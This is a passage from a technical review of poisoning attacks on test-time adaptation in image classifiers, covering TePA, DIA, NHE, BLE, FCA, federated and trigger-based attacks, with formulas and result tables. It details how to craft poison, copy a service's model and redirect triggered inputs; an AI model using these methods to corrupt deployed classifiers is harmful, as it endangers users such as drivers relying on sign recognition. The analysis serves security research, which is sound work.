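The goal is to lower the model's accuracy in general. After feeding in the poison, Cong and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 separate images. The poison is no longer in the batch by then, so any drop must come from something the model has stored. TENT and RPL also compute fresh BN statistics from these images, so the damage can only be in the scales and shifts.

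Freezing the BN statistics while the weights adapt would also isolate the weights. Wu and colleagues tried this without an attack, and accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 50 points across the three benchmarks, so a poisoning test in that configuration would mean little.

### TTT: damage to the feature extractor

Test-time training (TTT) uses a network with two heads on a shared feature extractor. One head classifies the object, and the other predicts the image's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Each incoming image updates the feature extractor and the rotation head but not the object head, and the updates carry over to the next image.

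Cong and colleagues attacked it by searching for a single perturbation that raises the rotation loss at all four angles. The system rotates the image itself, so it always trains on the correct angle and the wrong-label feedback described above does not occur. The harm comes from the size and direction of the updates. Poisoned images had a rotation loss of around 1.5 on the target, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct angle and a gradient of 0.78 on its logit. Benign images had losses close to zero and so barely moved the weights.

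On CIFAR-10 images with severe glass blur, 100 poisoned images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 62.9% to 26.0%, and 400 cut it to 24.0%. On clean images, the same attacks cut accuracy from 93.5% to 86.6% and 80.4% respectively. Accuracy fell far more on the blurred images, presumably because the model was already close to misclassifying many of them.

These networks used group normalisation, and the images arrived one at a time. No statistics passed from one image to another, so the entire drop came from changes to the weights. This result and Wu and colleagues' experiment with upside-down images are the clearest evidence that poisoned samples can do harm without BN. TePA also shows that the harm persists after the poisoning stops. But both experiments used TTT on CIFAR-sized images, and neither tested entropy minimisation on a network without BN layers.

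The claim that the attack transfers between architectures is also weaker for TTT than for the other methods, because the surrogate was itself a ResNet-18 with two heads. It branched one block earlier than the CIFAR-10 target and at the same block as the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

### DUA: damage to the running statistics

In the best-known result from the TePA experiments, accuracy falls from 76.20% to 41.83% after only 10 poisoned samples. Cong and colleagues attribute this drop to a TTT model in their introduction, but their detailed results place it under DUA, the method that keeps a running average of the BN statistics. The starting accuracy confirms that the result belongs to DUA, since the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.20% on clean CIFAR-100 images, while its TTT counterpart scores only 65.20% before any attack. DUA doesn't update any learned weights, so this result doesn't measure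 weight corruption. The effect still lasts, because DUA stores the distorted averages.

DUA makes 64 randomly flipped, cropped and rotated copies of each incoming image, computes the mean and variance over the copies, and blends these into the running averages. It has no loss for an attacker to raise, and an attacker doesn't need a surrogate model to poison it. Cong and colleagues made their poison by adding Gaussian noise to ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 29 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

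So few images can have such a large effect because the blending schedule gives early images more influence. Each new image's share starts at about 10% and decays towards 0.5%. With these experiments' settings, the first ten images together replace about 55% of the statistics saved from training. After 500 benign images, the next 20 would replace only about 10%.

The accuracies fit this arithmetic. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 20 noisy images lowered a fresh ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.0% to 77.5%. When the model had first adapted to 500 clean images, the same 20 lowered its accuracy only from 91.8% to 91.4%. The headline figure therefore applies to an attacker who reaches the model immediately after deployment or a reset, but the threat model gives the attacker no control over timing.

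It's also unclear how much of this damage is specific to an attack. Gaussian noise is one of the standard corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and a user with a bad camera could innocently submit similar images. When Cong and colleagues adapted the DUA model to ordinary low-contrast images, its accuracy on clean images fell to 65.4%, practically the same as after 100 poisoned images. They don't state how many low-contrast images the model received. For DUA, this comparison doesn't support their conclusion that poisoned samples consistently do the most harm.

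### TENT: damage to the scales and shifts

For TENT, the attacker raises the entropy of the surrogate's prediction as far as the pixel limit allows. Maximum entropy would produce no gradient, as derived above, but the poison came nowhere near it in practice. The batches that Cong and colleagues plotted for the ten-class target had average entropies below 1.0, with the poisoned ones higher than the benign ones. In that range, more entropy usually still means a larger gradient, although some individual images may lie past the peak. TENT then updates the scales and shifts to make the model more confident about images on which the leading class means little.

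The attack worked, but it needed far more poison. TENT processes images in batches of 200, and Cong and colleagues fed in up to 40 entirely poisoned batches, or 8,000 images. This reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.6% to 84.4% on clean images and from 63.9% to 57.4% on glass-blurred ones. The frozen model scored 58.1% on the blurred images, so the poison cancelled the benefit of adaptation there but did little further harm. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points for fog and 15.2 for low contrast. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 lost about 20 points on both clean and blurred images.

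Measured per image, TENT looks much safer than TTT. Cong and colleagues attribute the difference to TTT updating the whole feature extractor, while TENT changes only BN parameters. That is probably part of the reason, but TTT also updates after every image, while TENT updates once per 200. On blurred images, 100 TTT updates lowered accuracy by 36.9 points, and 40 TENT updates lowered it by 6.5. The gap is still clear when measured per update, but much smaller than when measured per image.

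Adapting to benign data first gave TENT little protection against poisoning. After 40 benign batches of blurred images, 40 poisoned batches lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 59.7%, a larger drop than for a model with no earlier adaptation. TENT's updates don't shrink over time as DUA's do.

### RPL: the same poison with a smaller effect

Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) changes the same scales and shifts as TENT, so the same parameters carry the damage forward. Cong and colleagues reused the images they had made for TENT, reasoning that higher entropy lowers the probability of the leading class and therefore raises RPL's loss too. With $p$ as that probability, the loss for one image is

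$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPL}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

with $q = 0.8$ in these experiments. Differentiating gives a gradient of size $p^{\,q}(1-p)$ on the leading logit. If the leading class has only 20%, an ordinary hard pseudo-label pulls with a strength of 0.80 and RPL with 0.22. So RPL weakens exactly those updates in which the pseudo-label is most likely to be wrong.

With RPL, forty poisoned batches lowered the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy by 7.7 points on fog and 10.1 on low contrast, compared with 12.5 and 15.2 with TENT. RPL also gained less from benign images, reaching 65.6% on blurred pictures after 40 batches, against 68.9% for TENT. Part of its robustness may therefore just come from changing the model less.

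### Poison mixed with ordinary traffic

Most of these results come from uninterrupted runs of poisoned inputs. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised this as a concern, because poison may make up a much larger share of inputs within the attack window than of all traffic. They also noted that the attack requires many users to update the same model, which is plausible for cars that read road signs but limits where the attack applies.

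Cong and colleagues tested streams that mixed poisoned and benign samples. With 40 batches and a 20% chance that each sample was poisoned, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean images, 6.6 on glass blur, 4.9 on fog and 11.6 on low contrast. The TTT model's accuracy on clean images was 93.4% after 100 benign images and 88.5% when about half of the 100 were poisoned. Their introduction reports a drop of 6.13 points for a TTT model at a poisoning ratio of 0.1, without naming the network or the test images. They label the DUA result as TTT in the same sentence, so the 6.13-point drop may also belong to another method.

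A real service with thousands of users would probably see shares well below 10%, and these experiments say little about that range.

### How far benign images undo the damage

If benign images quickly repair the model, an attacker has to keep submitting poison. Cong and colleagues tested whether they do by following the poison with benign images of the same kind as the test images. All accuracies in the table are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For TTT and DUA, 100 poisoned images were followed by 500 benign ones. For TENT and RPL, 40 batches of 200 poisoned images were followed by 40 benign batches.

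| Method | Test images | Before | After poison | After poison, then benign images | After benign images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Clean | 93.5% | 86.6% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| TTT | Glass blur | 62.9% | 26.0% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| DUA | Clean | 93.0% | 65.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| DUA | Glass blur | 58.1% | 46.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| TENT | Clean | 91.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| TENT | Glass blur | 63.9% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 68.9% |
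| RPL | Clean | 91.6% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| RPL | Glass blur | 63.9% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 65.6% |

DUA recovers almost completely because new statistics replace the old ones. For the same reason, the order in which the images arrive matters a great deal. With 500 poisoned and 500 benign images, accuracy on blurred images was 66.2% when the poisoned images came first and 44.4% when they came last.

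TTT recovers more slowly. On blurred pictures, the first 50 benign images raised accuracy only from 26.0% to 29.5%, and the model needed between 500 and 2,000 to return to its starting accuracy. This is at least five benign images for every poisoned one, which is consistent with the weak gradients that benign images produce. After 5,000 benign images, the model no longer differed from the unattacked one. Even after 400 poisoned images, it eventually reached 71.5%, so ordinary adaptation could still repair the weights.

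Cong and colleagues' results for TENT and RPL don't establish that recovery is "inevitable", as they call it. They leave irreversible damage to future work. After as many benign batches as poisoned ones, TENT had regained only about half of the accuracy it had lost on blurred images and was still 8 points behind the unattacked model. RPL had regained little more than a quarter of its loss on clean images, and its accuracy had hardly improved over the last 30 benign batches.

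A likely reason is that the methods learn from different signals. TTT trains on rotation angles that are always correct, so benign images keep training the feature extractor towards useful features. TENT and RPL learn from the damaged model's predictions, and when those are wrong, benign images reinforce the error. The experiments stopped at 40 benign batches, so it's unclear whether the remaining damage would have faded with more.

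## How much harm remains when the attacker cannot see other users' data

The first two papers on test-time poisoning gave the attacker advantages that a stranger submitting pictures to a cloud service wouldn't have. DIA's attacker reads the current weights and the other users' images, and in most of the TePA experiments a run of poisoned images arrives before any benign image. Su and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that such tests may overstate the risk. They reran versions of both attacks under stricter rules for the attacker and concluded that TTA methods "are more robust than previously believed". That conclusion fits some methods much better than others. One of their own attacks raised TENT's error rate on benign images from 19.7% to 73.9%.

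### Stricter rules for the attacker

Su and colleagues assume the grey-box attacker described earlier, who knows the architecture and initial weights but sees only their own images. This attacker has to poison the model while it is adapting to other users' images. Every image the attacker submits counts towards a budget, including any sent just to probe the model. They reason that one user repeatedly sending the same kind of query could easily set off an alarm.

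They fault TePA only for its timing. This is a little harsh, since Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed poisoned and benign samples.

The new attacker knows more than TePA's attacker in two respects. It starts from the model's true initial weights, and it uses the full list of class probabilities that the service returns for each image. A service that trained its own model in private, or returned only the top label, would be harder to attack this way.

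### Why poison aimed at visible images may leave the weights sound

DIA optimizes its poison through the current batch's statistics while holding the weights fixed, so it doesn't optimize for a harmful weight update. The poison might still make TENT's gradient step harmful, but only by chance.

Su and colleagues found that hiding the benign images doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the attacker optimises the poison against some of their own clean images as stand-ins, the search finds what Su and colleagues call a "trivial solution" that skews the normalisation of the stand-ins. Its effect largely vanishes when poison and benign images are in separate batches. The attacker also uses half of the budget on clean images.

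The benchmark's formal definition puts poisoned and benign images into the same batch, but the appendix describes whole poisoned batches placed between benign ones. With that layout, if a method recomputes its statistics for every batch, poisoned images can harm benign ones only through the stored weights. The benchmark therefore tests the lasting effect of poisoning, which the original DIA experiments could not isolate. It provides almost no evidence about users who do share a batch with a grey-box attacker, and their risk may be higher.

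### Building the poison without the current weights

The attack keeps a surrogate model that starts as a copy of the public initial weights. For each poisoned batch, the attacker

1. takes ordinary images whose correct labels they know,
2. alters the images over 40 steps to lower an attack loss on the surrogate, moving each pixel by 0.01 per step and by at most 0.3 in total on a scale from 0 to 1,
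3. submits the finished images once and records the class probabilities that come back, and
4. trains the surrogate for ten steps to reproduce those probabilities.

All 40 steps of the search run on the attacker's own computer, so the service sees only the finished images. If $h(x;\theta_t)$ is the service's prediction and $h(x;\hat\theta_t)$ the surrogate's, the training loss in the last step is the average over the attacker's images of

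$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

This copying works well. In one test on CIFAR-10-C, poison built on the initial weights raised the benign error rate to 23.3% for EATA and 38.1% for TENT. Poison built on the updated surrogate raised it to 45.2% and 54.1%, compared with 52.3% and 56.8% for poison built on the true current weights. Keeping the current weights secret gave these models little protection as long as the service returned class probabilities.

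#### Keeping the features ordinary

Poison that looks strange to the network may teach it something about strange images only. Su and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unusual features. At several layers, they fit a Gaussian to the feature values of the clean image and another to those of its poisoned version, then penalise the divergence between the two:

$$\min_{X_p}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\Sigma_l)\big)$$

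Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the attack loss, $L$ is the number of layers, and the tildes mark the poisoned version. The weights $\lambda_l$ start at zero and grow as long as the features differ. The penalty leaves out the final features, which determine the label, because the poisoned image is supposed to get a wrong label.

Their main justification comes from learning theory. They argue that if poisoned and benign images have the same feature distribution, an attack that succeeds on the poisoned images will also succeed on the benign ones. Taken literally, this implies too much, because a network that could not distinguish the two kinds of image would already misclassify the benign ones before any weight update. Their appendix gives a more convincing explanation: the model learns to link ordinary intermediate features with a wrong label, then gives that label to later images with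 similar features.

How much the penalty helps depends on the attack. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the attack designed to produce confident wrong predictions has almost no effect without the penalty, leaving the benign error rate at 20.2%. Adding the penalty raises that rate to 54.1%. For the attack designed to produce uncertain predictions, the penalty raises the error rate by only about one point, from 72.8% to 73.9%. When Su and colleagues used the initial weights instead of the updated surrogate, the penalty weakened this second attack, lowering the error rate from 63.0% to 37.3%. An attacker with only the public weights would therefore do better without the penalty, and could still more than triple TENT's error rate.

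### Uncertain and confident wrong predictions

TePA's poison for TENT raises entropy, but an image with high entropy may still have its correct class slightly ahead, and entropy minimisation then reinforces the right label. The Notch High Entropy attack (NHE) avoids this by pushing the correct class towards zero and spreading the probability evenly over the rest. With $K$ classes and correct label $y$, it minimises

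$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NHE}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log h_k(x)$$

A perfect NHE image would be harmless to TENT. It would give the correct class zero probability and all the wrong classes equal probability, so the entropy gradient on every logit would be zero, as it is for a perfectly uniform prediction. The attack relies on images that fall slightly short of this. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class 1%, one wrong class 19% and each of the other eight 10%. The entropy gradient then pushes the leading wrong class up with a strength of 0.103 and the correct class down with a strength of 0.024 in a TENT step. Nearly any imbalance between the wrong classes is enough, and the attacker doesn't have to choose which one leads.

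Uncertain predictions are easy to filter out, however, as EATA and SAR do. The Balanced Low Entropy attack (BLE) instead makes the model confident of a wrong label. Su and colleagues found that raising the loss on the correct label, the usual way to make an adversarial example, tends to push many images towards the same wrong class. Methods such as EATA and ROID give repetitive predictions less weight. BLE keeps a running record of which classes the model confuses and assigns each class a different wrong label, so the poisoned predictions look as varied as ordinary ones. For example, cats might always be classified as dogs, and trucks as ships.

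A highly confident prediction produces only a small entropy gradient, so each BLE image should move the weights less than a good NHE image does. But the poisoned cat images all push the weights in the same direction, so the small updates can add up.

### Benign error on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Su and colleagues ran every attack on the same stream of images at corruption severity 5. The attacker supplied half of the images, and the model adapted continually as the type of corruption changed. In the "uniform" schedule, poisoned batches arrived at regular intervals. The table gives benign error rates on CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted model's error rate is 43.8%. MaxCE is the usual method for generating adversarial examples, and TTAC is an adaptation method that updates the whole feature extractor to align test features with training features.

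| Method | No attack | Adapted DIA | Adapted TePA | MaxCE | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 18.6% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 20.8% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 18.2% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 17.8% | 18.5% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
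| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

The paper calls these figures "attack success rates", although they count every misclassified benign image, including those the model would get wrong anyway. CoTTA's 18.1% under BLE is less than two points above its error rate without the attack. The 73.9% for NHE also can't be compared with DIA's original success rates, which counted only predictions that matched the attacker's chosen label.

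DIA raised TENT's error rate by 6.3 points and barely affected the other six methods. This supports the suspicion that its earlier success came from the batch statistics and that it did little to the weights. But the adapted version is also limited because it uses the initial weights and poisons only half of the attacker's images, with the other half standing in for benign images. The initial weights don't seem to be the main problem, because TENT's error rate rose by only one more point, to 27.0%, when Su and colleagues gave DIA their updated surrogate and the feature penalty.

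NHE and BLE did far more damage to the methods with few safeguards. Under NHE, TENT and RPL made many more mistakes than an unadapted model. EATA held up better against NHE, as expected, since it skips uncertain images, but BLE pushed its error rate slightly above that of the unadapted model. CoTTA and ROID barely changed under any attack. Both average weights, and Su and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to averaging and to training on altered copies of each image.

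On ImageNet-C the differences are smaller. Here the unadapted model has an error rate of 82.1%.

| Method | No attack | Adapted DIA | Adapted TePA | MaxCE | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 63.5% | 67.2% | 75.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 61.3% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 63.0% | 64.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| ROID | 53.4% | 57.0% | 59.8% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 57.7% |

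Even under attack, every adapted model still beats the unadapted one. But CoTTA and ROID are less robust here than on the small images. MaxCE, which did no harm on CIFAR-10-C, raised their error rates by about six points, more than NHE or BLE did. When the attacker sent the poison in a short burst, MaxCE raised the error rate by 9.9 points for CoTTA and 9.4 for ROID. A defender couldn't safely judge these methods by the two new attacks alone.

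Su and colleagues report that poison generally works better in bursts than when evenly spaced. The advantage was small on CIFAR-10-C, where NHE produced an average error across the seven methods of 36.8% in bursts and 36.3% when evenly spaced.

### TENT fails on CIFAR-100-C without an attack

On CIFAR-100-C, NHE raised TENT's benign error rate from 60.3% to 92.1%. The unadapted model's error rate was 46.2%, so an operator would have done better to switch TENT off even with no attacker present. RPL was also slightly worse than no adaptation, at 47.1% without an attacker. Wang and colleagues reported an error rate of 37.3% for TENT on the same benchmark, with a different network. In the tests by Su and colleagues, the model passes through one type of corruption after another, which gives mistakes much longer to accumulate.

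Some attacks improved the model's accuracy. MaxCE lowered TENT's error rate from 60.3% to 42.4% and RPL's from 47.1% to 39.0%. BLE without the feature penalty, built on the initial weights, lowered TENT's error rate to 34.2%. A plausible explanation is that the model classifies these images very confidently, so they produce almost no gradient. If they replace ordinary images that would have changed the weights, the model would take fewer harmful steps and collapse more slowly.

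On this benchmark, then, NHE partly speeds up a failure already under way in TENT and RPL. SAR and EATA provide better evidence of the attacks' effect because both worked normally without an attack. NHE raised SAR's error rate from 31.6% to 56.1%, and BLE raised EATA's from 32.2% to 47.3%, leaving both worse than the unadapted model. CoTTA's error rate rose by less than one percentage point under any attack, and ROID's by about three at most.

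### How much poison the attack needs

For a study about realism, assuming that half the stream is poison is generous to the attacker. If the stream is the usual 150,000 CIFAR-10-C images at one severity, the attacker submits 75,000 of them. The appendix has results for smaller shares of poison. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the benign error rate on CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | Attack | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
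|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | NHE | 18.5 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| TENT | BLE | 1.7 | 7.2 | 34.4 |
| EATA | NHE | 1.6 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| EATA | BLE | 4.2 | 10.5 | 27.2 |
| SAR | NHE | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| SAR | BLE | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.9 |

Su and colleagues say that both attacks are effective at every budget. That is clearly true for NHE against TENT, where the error rate nearly doubles even at 10%. In the other rows, the effect at 10% is between 0.4 and 4.2 points, which an operator might not notice. They report no results below 10%, where a busy public service would probably operate.

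The pixel limit is also high, at 0.3, or about 76 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than twice what TePA allowed. Su and colleagues note that severe corruption makes the changes harder to see. The poison would be much easier to spot on a service that mostly receives clean photographs.

These results also don't show that CoTTA-like methods would withstand other attack strategies. *R.I.P* (2024) presents a black-box attack on continual TTA that resubmits samples the model has mislabelled until the model collapses. The attack exploits the random image transformations that many of these methods apply during adaptation, and the assumption that samples arrive independently. It needs no optimised perturbation, and an ordinary user could cause the same failure by accidentally sending a similar sequence of images. Su and colleagues count such transformations among the features that make a method robust,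 so their effect may depend on the attack.

### When many clients share their adapted models

In federated learning, each client (a participant, such as a phone) trains on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the new shared model to every client. *FedPoisonTTP*, published in 2025 and then at a CVPR workshop in 2026, combines this with TTA. Each client adapts to its own unlabelled images, so the averaging can spread harm from poisoned images to clients that never received any.

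The threat model has a single malicious client. It sees the shared model that the server sends out but no other client's data or weight changes. To predict the next shared model, it uses

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\left(\widehat{\Delta\theta}_{\text{others}} + \Delta\theta_a\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the server's step size and $\Delta\theta_a$ is the change that the malicious client plans to send. It estimates the others' contribution from the way the shared model moved in earlier rounds, after subtracting its own part. It then builds poison with NHE or BLE and a simpler version of the feature penalty, and keeps the size of its weight change within normal bounds.

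Someone who fully controls a client could also send a harmful weight change directly, without poisoning any images. Poisoned images make the most sense for an attacker who can influence what a client's camera records but not the software that adapts the model.

In the main experiments, five of the ten clients are malicious, and half of the images in each malicious client's batches are poisoned, so a quarter of all images are poisoned. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy at severity 5, with and without sharing. The sharing columns use FedAvg, the standard averaging method.

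| Benchmark | Method | No sharing, no attack | No sharing, attack | Sharing, no attack | Sharing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 81.8% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 68.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | CoTTA | 66.2% | 61.7% | 65.9% | 50.7% |

With TENT, sharing weights lowered honest clients' accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13 on CIFAR-100-C. Their own batches contained no poison, so the damage must have come through the shared weights. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT's accuracy ended only two points above an unadapted model's, and CoTTA's ended below the unadapted model's.

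CoTTA seems to do worse than TENT here, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this to the larger number of parameters that CoTTA updates. But honest CoTTA clients also lost 3.3 and 4.5 points when nobody shared anything and no poison could have reached them. The paper doesn't explain these losses. If we subtract the losses without sharing, TENT loses 3.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and CoTTA loses 3.5, while on CIFAR-100-C TENT loses 11.6 and CoTTA loses 10.8. This rough correction removes most of the evidence that CoTTA is more vulnerable, but CoTTA is still not nearly immune, as it was in the single-server tests.

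The paper says that the feature penalty strengthens the attack, but its results are mixed. With NHE against TENT, the penalty lowered honest clients' accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 58.3% to 55.2%, but on CIFAR-10-C their accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (78.0%) than without it (77.5%). BLE hardly affected honest clients on CIFAR-10-C with or without the penalty. Three other ways of combining the clients' updates gave almost the same results as FedAvg, but none of them was designed to resist malicious clients, so the experiments don't show whether the attack would still work if the server screened out suspicious updates.

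Overall accuracy, which also counts the unpoisoned images on malicious clients, fell from 78.2% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C when the batch size shrank from 200 to 10. The paper's explanation is that each poisoned image has more influence in a small batch. But small batches make recomputed BN statistics less accurate even without an attack, and using them raised the number of sharing rounds from 75 to 1,500, so the poison may account for only part of the drop.

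## Attacks that misclassify only inputs carrying a trigger

The attacks tested under the stricter rules raise the error rate on all users' images. An operator without true labels can't measure that rate directly but can count how often the model predicts each label.

### Counting the predicted labels

In a service with ten equally common classes and batches of 200 images, each label should come up about 20 times per batch, with a standard deviation of about 4. If an attacker makes the model label every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the "speed limit" label comes up about 40 times, nearly five standard deviations above the expected count, and "stop" disappears. Simply counting the labels would reveal this within one batch.

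*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, by Nguyen and Nguyen (May 2026), describes the main weakness of earlier targeted attacks as their effect on images the attacker did not target. Adaptation changes statistics and weights that the whole batch shares, so pushing some images towards a label also pushes similar images towards it.

Some earlier attacks don't fit that description. The targeted version of DIA aimed at a single image, although Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see it. BLE assigns each class its own wrong label, so it would leave the counts unchanged if all classes were equally common and the attack worked perfectly.

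Counting also requires a stable baseline. The mix of images that real users send can change from hour to hour, so an operator who treated every change as an attack would get many false alarms.

### FCA: an attack without true labels

The attacker may not have true labels either. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, note that DIA's indiscriminate version needs the correct label of every benign image, while even a malicious insider would see only the model's predictions. When they gave DIA the predicted labels instead, it almost stopped working. They attribute the failure to noise in those labels, but noise can't be the whole explanation if the labels were about as accurate as the adapted model, which classified roughly four in five images correctly.

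Their Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) relies on the geometry of the network's features instead. In a well-trained network, the features just before the final layer cluster tightly around one average per class, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average. For each benign image $i$, let $h_i$ be its features before the model updates and $h_i'$ its features afterwards. Let $\mu_{\hat c_i}$ be the average for the class the model predicts, $\mu_G$ the average over the whole batch, and $p_i$ the probability of the predicted class. With $d$ as the cosine distance, the attacker maximises

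$$\sum_i \Big[\, d(h_i, \mu_{\hat c_i}) \;-\; d(h_i, \mu_G) \;+\; p_i\, d(h_i, h_i') \,\Big]$$

This objective has three terms, which move each image away from its predicted class, draw the classes together, and reward any large change in an image's features. The third term alone produced most of the increase in TENT's benign error rate on CIFAR-10-C, raising it from 19.7% to 33.1%, compared with 38.0% for all three terms.

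Rifat and colleagues poisoned 40 images in each batch of 200 and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives benign error rates.

| Benchmark | Method | No attack | DIA, true labels | DIA, predicted labels | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | BN statistics only | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | BN statistics only | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
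| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 49.4% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-C | BN statistics only | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 42.3% | 50.7% | 45.1% | 50.6% |

FCA did better than DIA on CIFAR-10-C and about equally well on the other two benchmarks, without using any true labels. It harmed the method that updates no weights as much as it harmed TENT, so nearly all of the harm looks like a same-batch effect. The harm shrank with fewer poisoned images, and ten raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C to only 24.8%.

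In these tests, the attacker knows the current weights and computes the loss on other users' images. In a second set of tests, the attacker had only the initial weights, which typically made FCA about two points less effective. Nguyen and Nguyen list FCA as a grey-box, targeted attack that needs no user data. This classification doesn't match Rifat and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker wants to degrade all benign predictions.

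### Redirecting only marked images

The sample-wise attack is meant to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label to any image that carries a trigger, whatever its class, without changing its other predictions. The attacker never sees the victims' images. The trigger gets into them outside the service, for example as a sticker on an object that the victim's camera records.

The sample-wise attack resembles a backdoor but works differently. In a typical backdoor attack, such as those that *TED-LaST* (2025) considers, the attacker adds training images that carry the trigger and the target label, and the model learns to connect the two. In the sample-wise attack, the model starts out clean, and the attacker submits images that contain small perturbations instead of the trigger. These perturbations change how the model processes a triggered image in the same batch.

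This is again a grey-box attacker, who in this case doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses. To find the perturbations, the attacker repeats these steps 500 times on their own computer:

1. Build a practice batch from the attacker's own images. Between 5% and 20% of them get the trigger and stand in for the victims' images. Another 40% to 60% are supporting images, which get the current perturbations. The rest stay unchanged and play the part of ordinary traffic.
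2. Run the batch through the initial model, computing BN statistics over all of it.
3. Compute one loss for success and another for stealth.
4. Adjust the perturbations to lower the losses, keeping every pixel within 16/255 of its original value.

Write $\hat V$ for the triggered images, $\hat S$ for the supporting images with their perturbations, $B$ for the ordinary images, and $V$ and $S$ for the clean versions of the first two groups. The losses are

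$$L_{\text{cls}} = \text{CE}\big(f([\hat V, \hat S, B])\big|_{\hat V},\; y_{\text{tgt}}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{stl}} = \text{KL}\big(p([V, S, B])\big|_{B} \;\|\; p([\hat V, \hat S, B])\big|_{B}\big)$$

where the bar means that only the predictions for that group count. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is low when the model gives triggered images the target label $y_{\text{tgt}}$. $L_{\text{stl}}$ is low when the predictions on ordinary images are the same as they would be in a clean batch. The supporting images change from one practice batch to the next, so by the end every image has a perturbation that works in many different mixtures.

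### When success and stealth conflict

Nguyen and Nguyen found that the gradients of the two losses pointed more than 90 degrees apart in 99.9% of steps. When the attacker simply adds the losses, much of the attack gradient therefore cancels out, and success on CIFAR-10-C falls to 37.7%. Two standard techniques for conflicting gradients, PCGrad and CAGrad, reached only 38.6% and 48.7% because they treat both goals as equally important.

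The sample-wise attack gives priority to success. Let $a$ be the gradient of the attack loss and $c$ that of the stealth loss. The update direction $d$ solves

$$\max_{d}\;\min_{0\le w\le 1}\;\big(wa + (1-w)c\big)^{\top} d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|d-a\|_M \le \tfrac12 \|a\|$$

The attacker looks for the direction $d$ that best serves every mixture of the two goals while staying close to $a$. The distance measure $M$ penalizes movement from $a$ towards $c$ more heavily the more the two disagree. For example, if the cosine between them is −0.5, the CIFAR settings allow only a quarter of the usual movement in that direction. The constraint also guarantees that $a^{\top}d \ge \tfrac12\|a\|^2$, so a small enough step along $d$ always lowers the attack loss, at no less than half the rate of a step along $a$. Clipping the pixels can break this guarantee, but it did so in only about 3% of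 steps.

With this rule, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time. The rate was 87.4% when the attacker ignored stealth and 79.9% when the distance measure treated all directions alike. The main results for the same setting average 92.0%, compared with 91.0% here, so small differences between these figures mean little. The comparison also covers only CIFAR-10-C with one trigger. On ImageNet-C, the extra penalty for moving towards $c$ is a thousand times smaller and has almost no effect.

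### Success by benchmark and trigger

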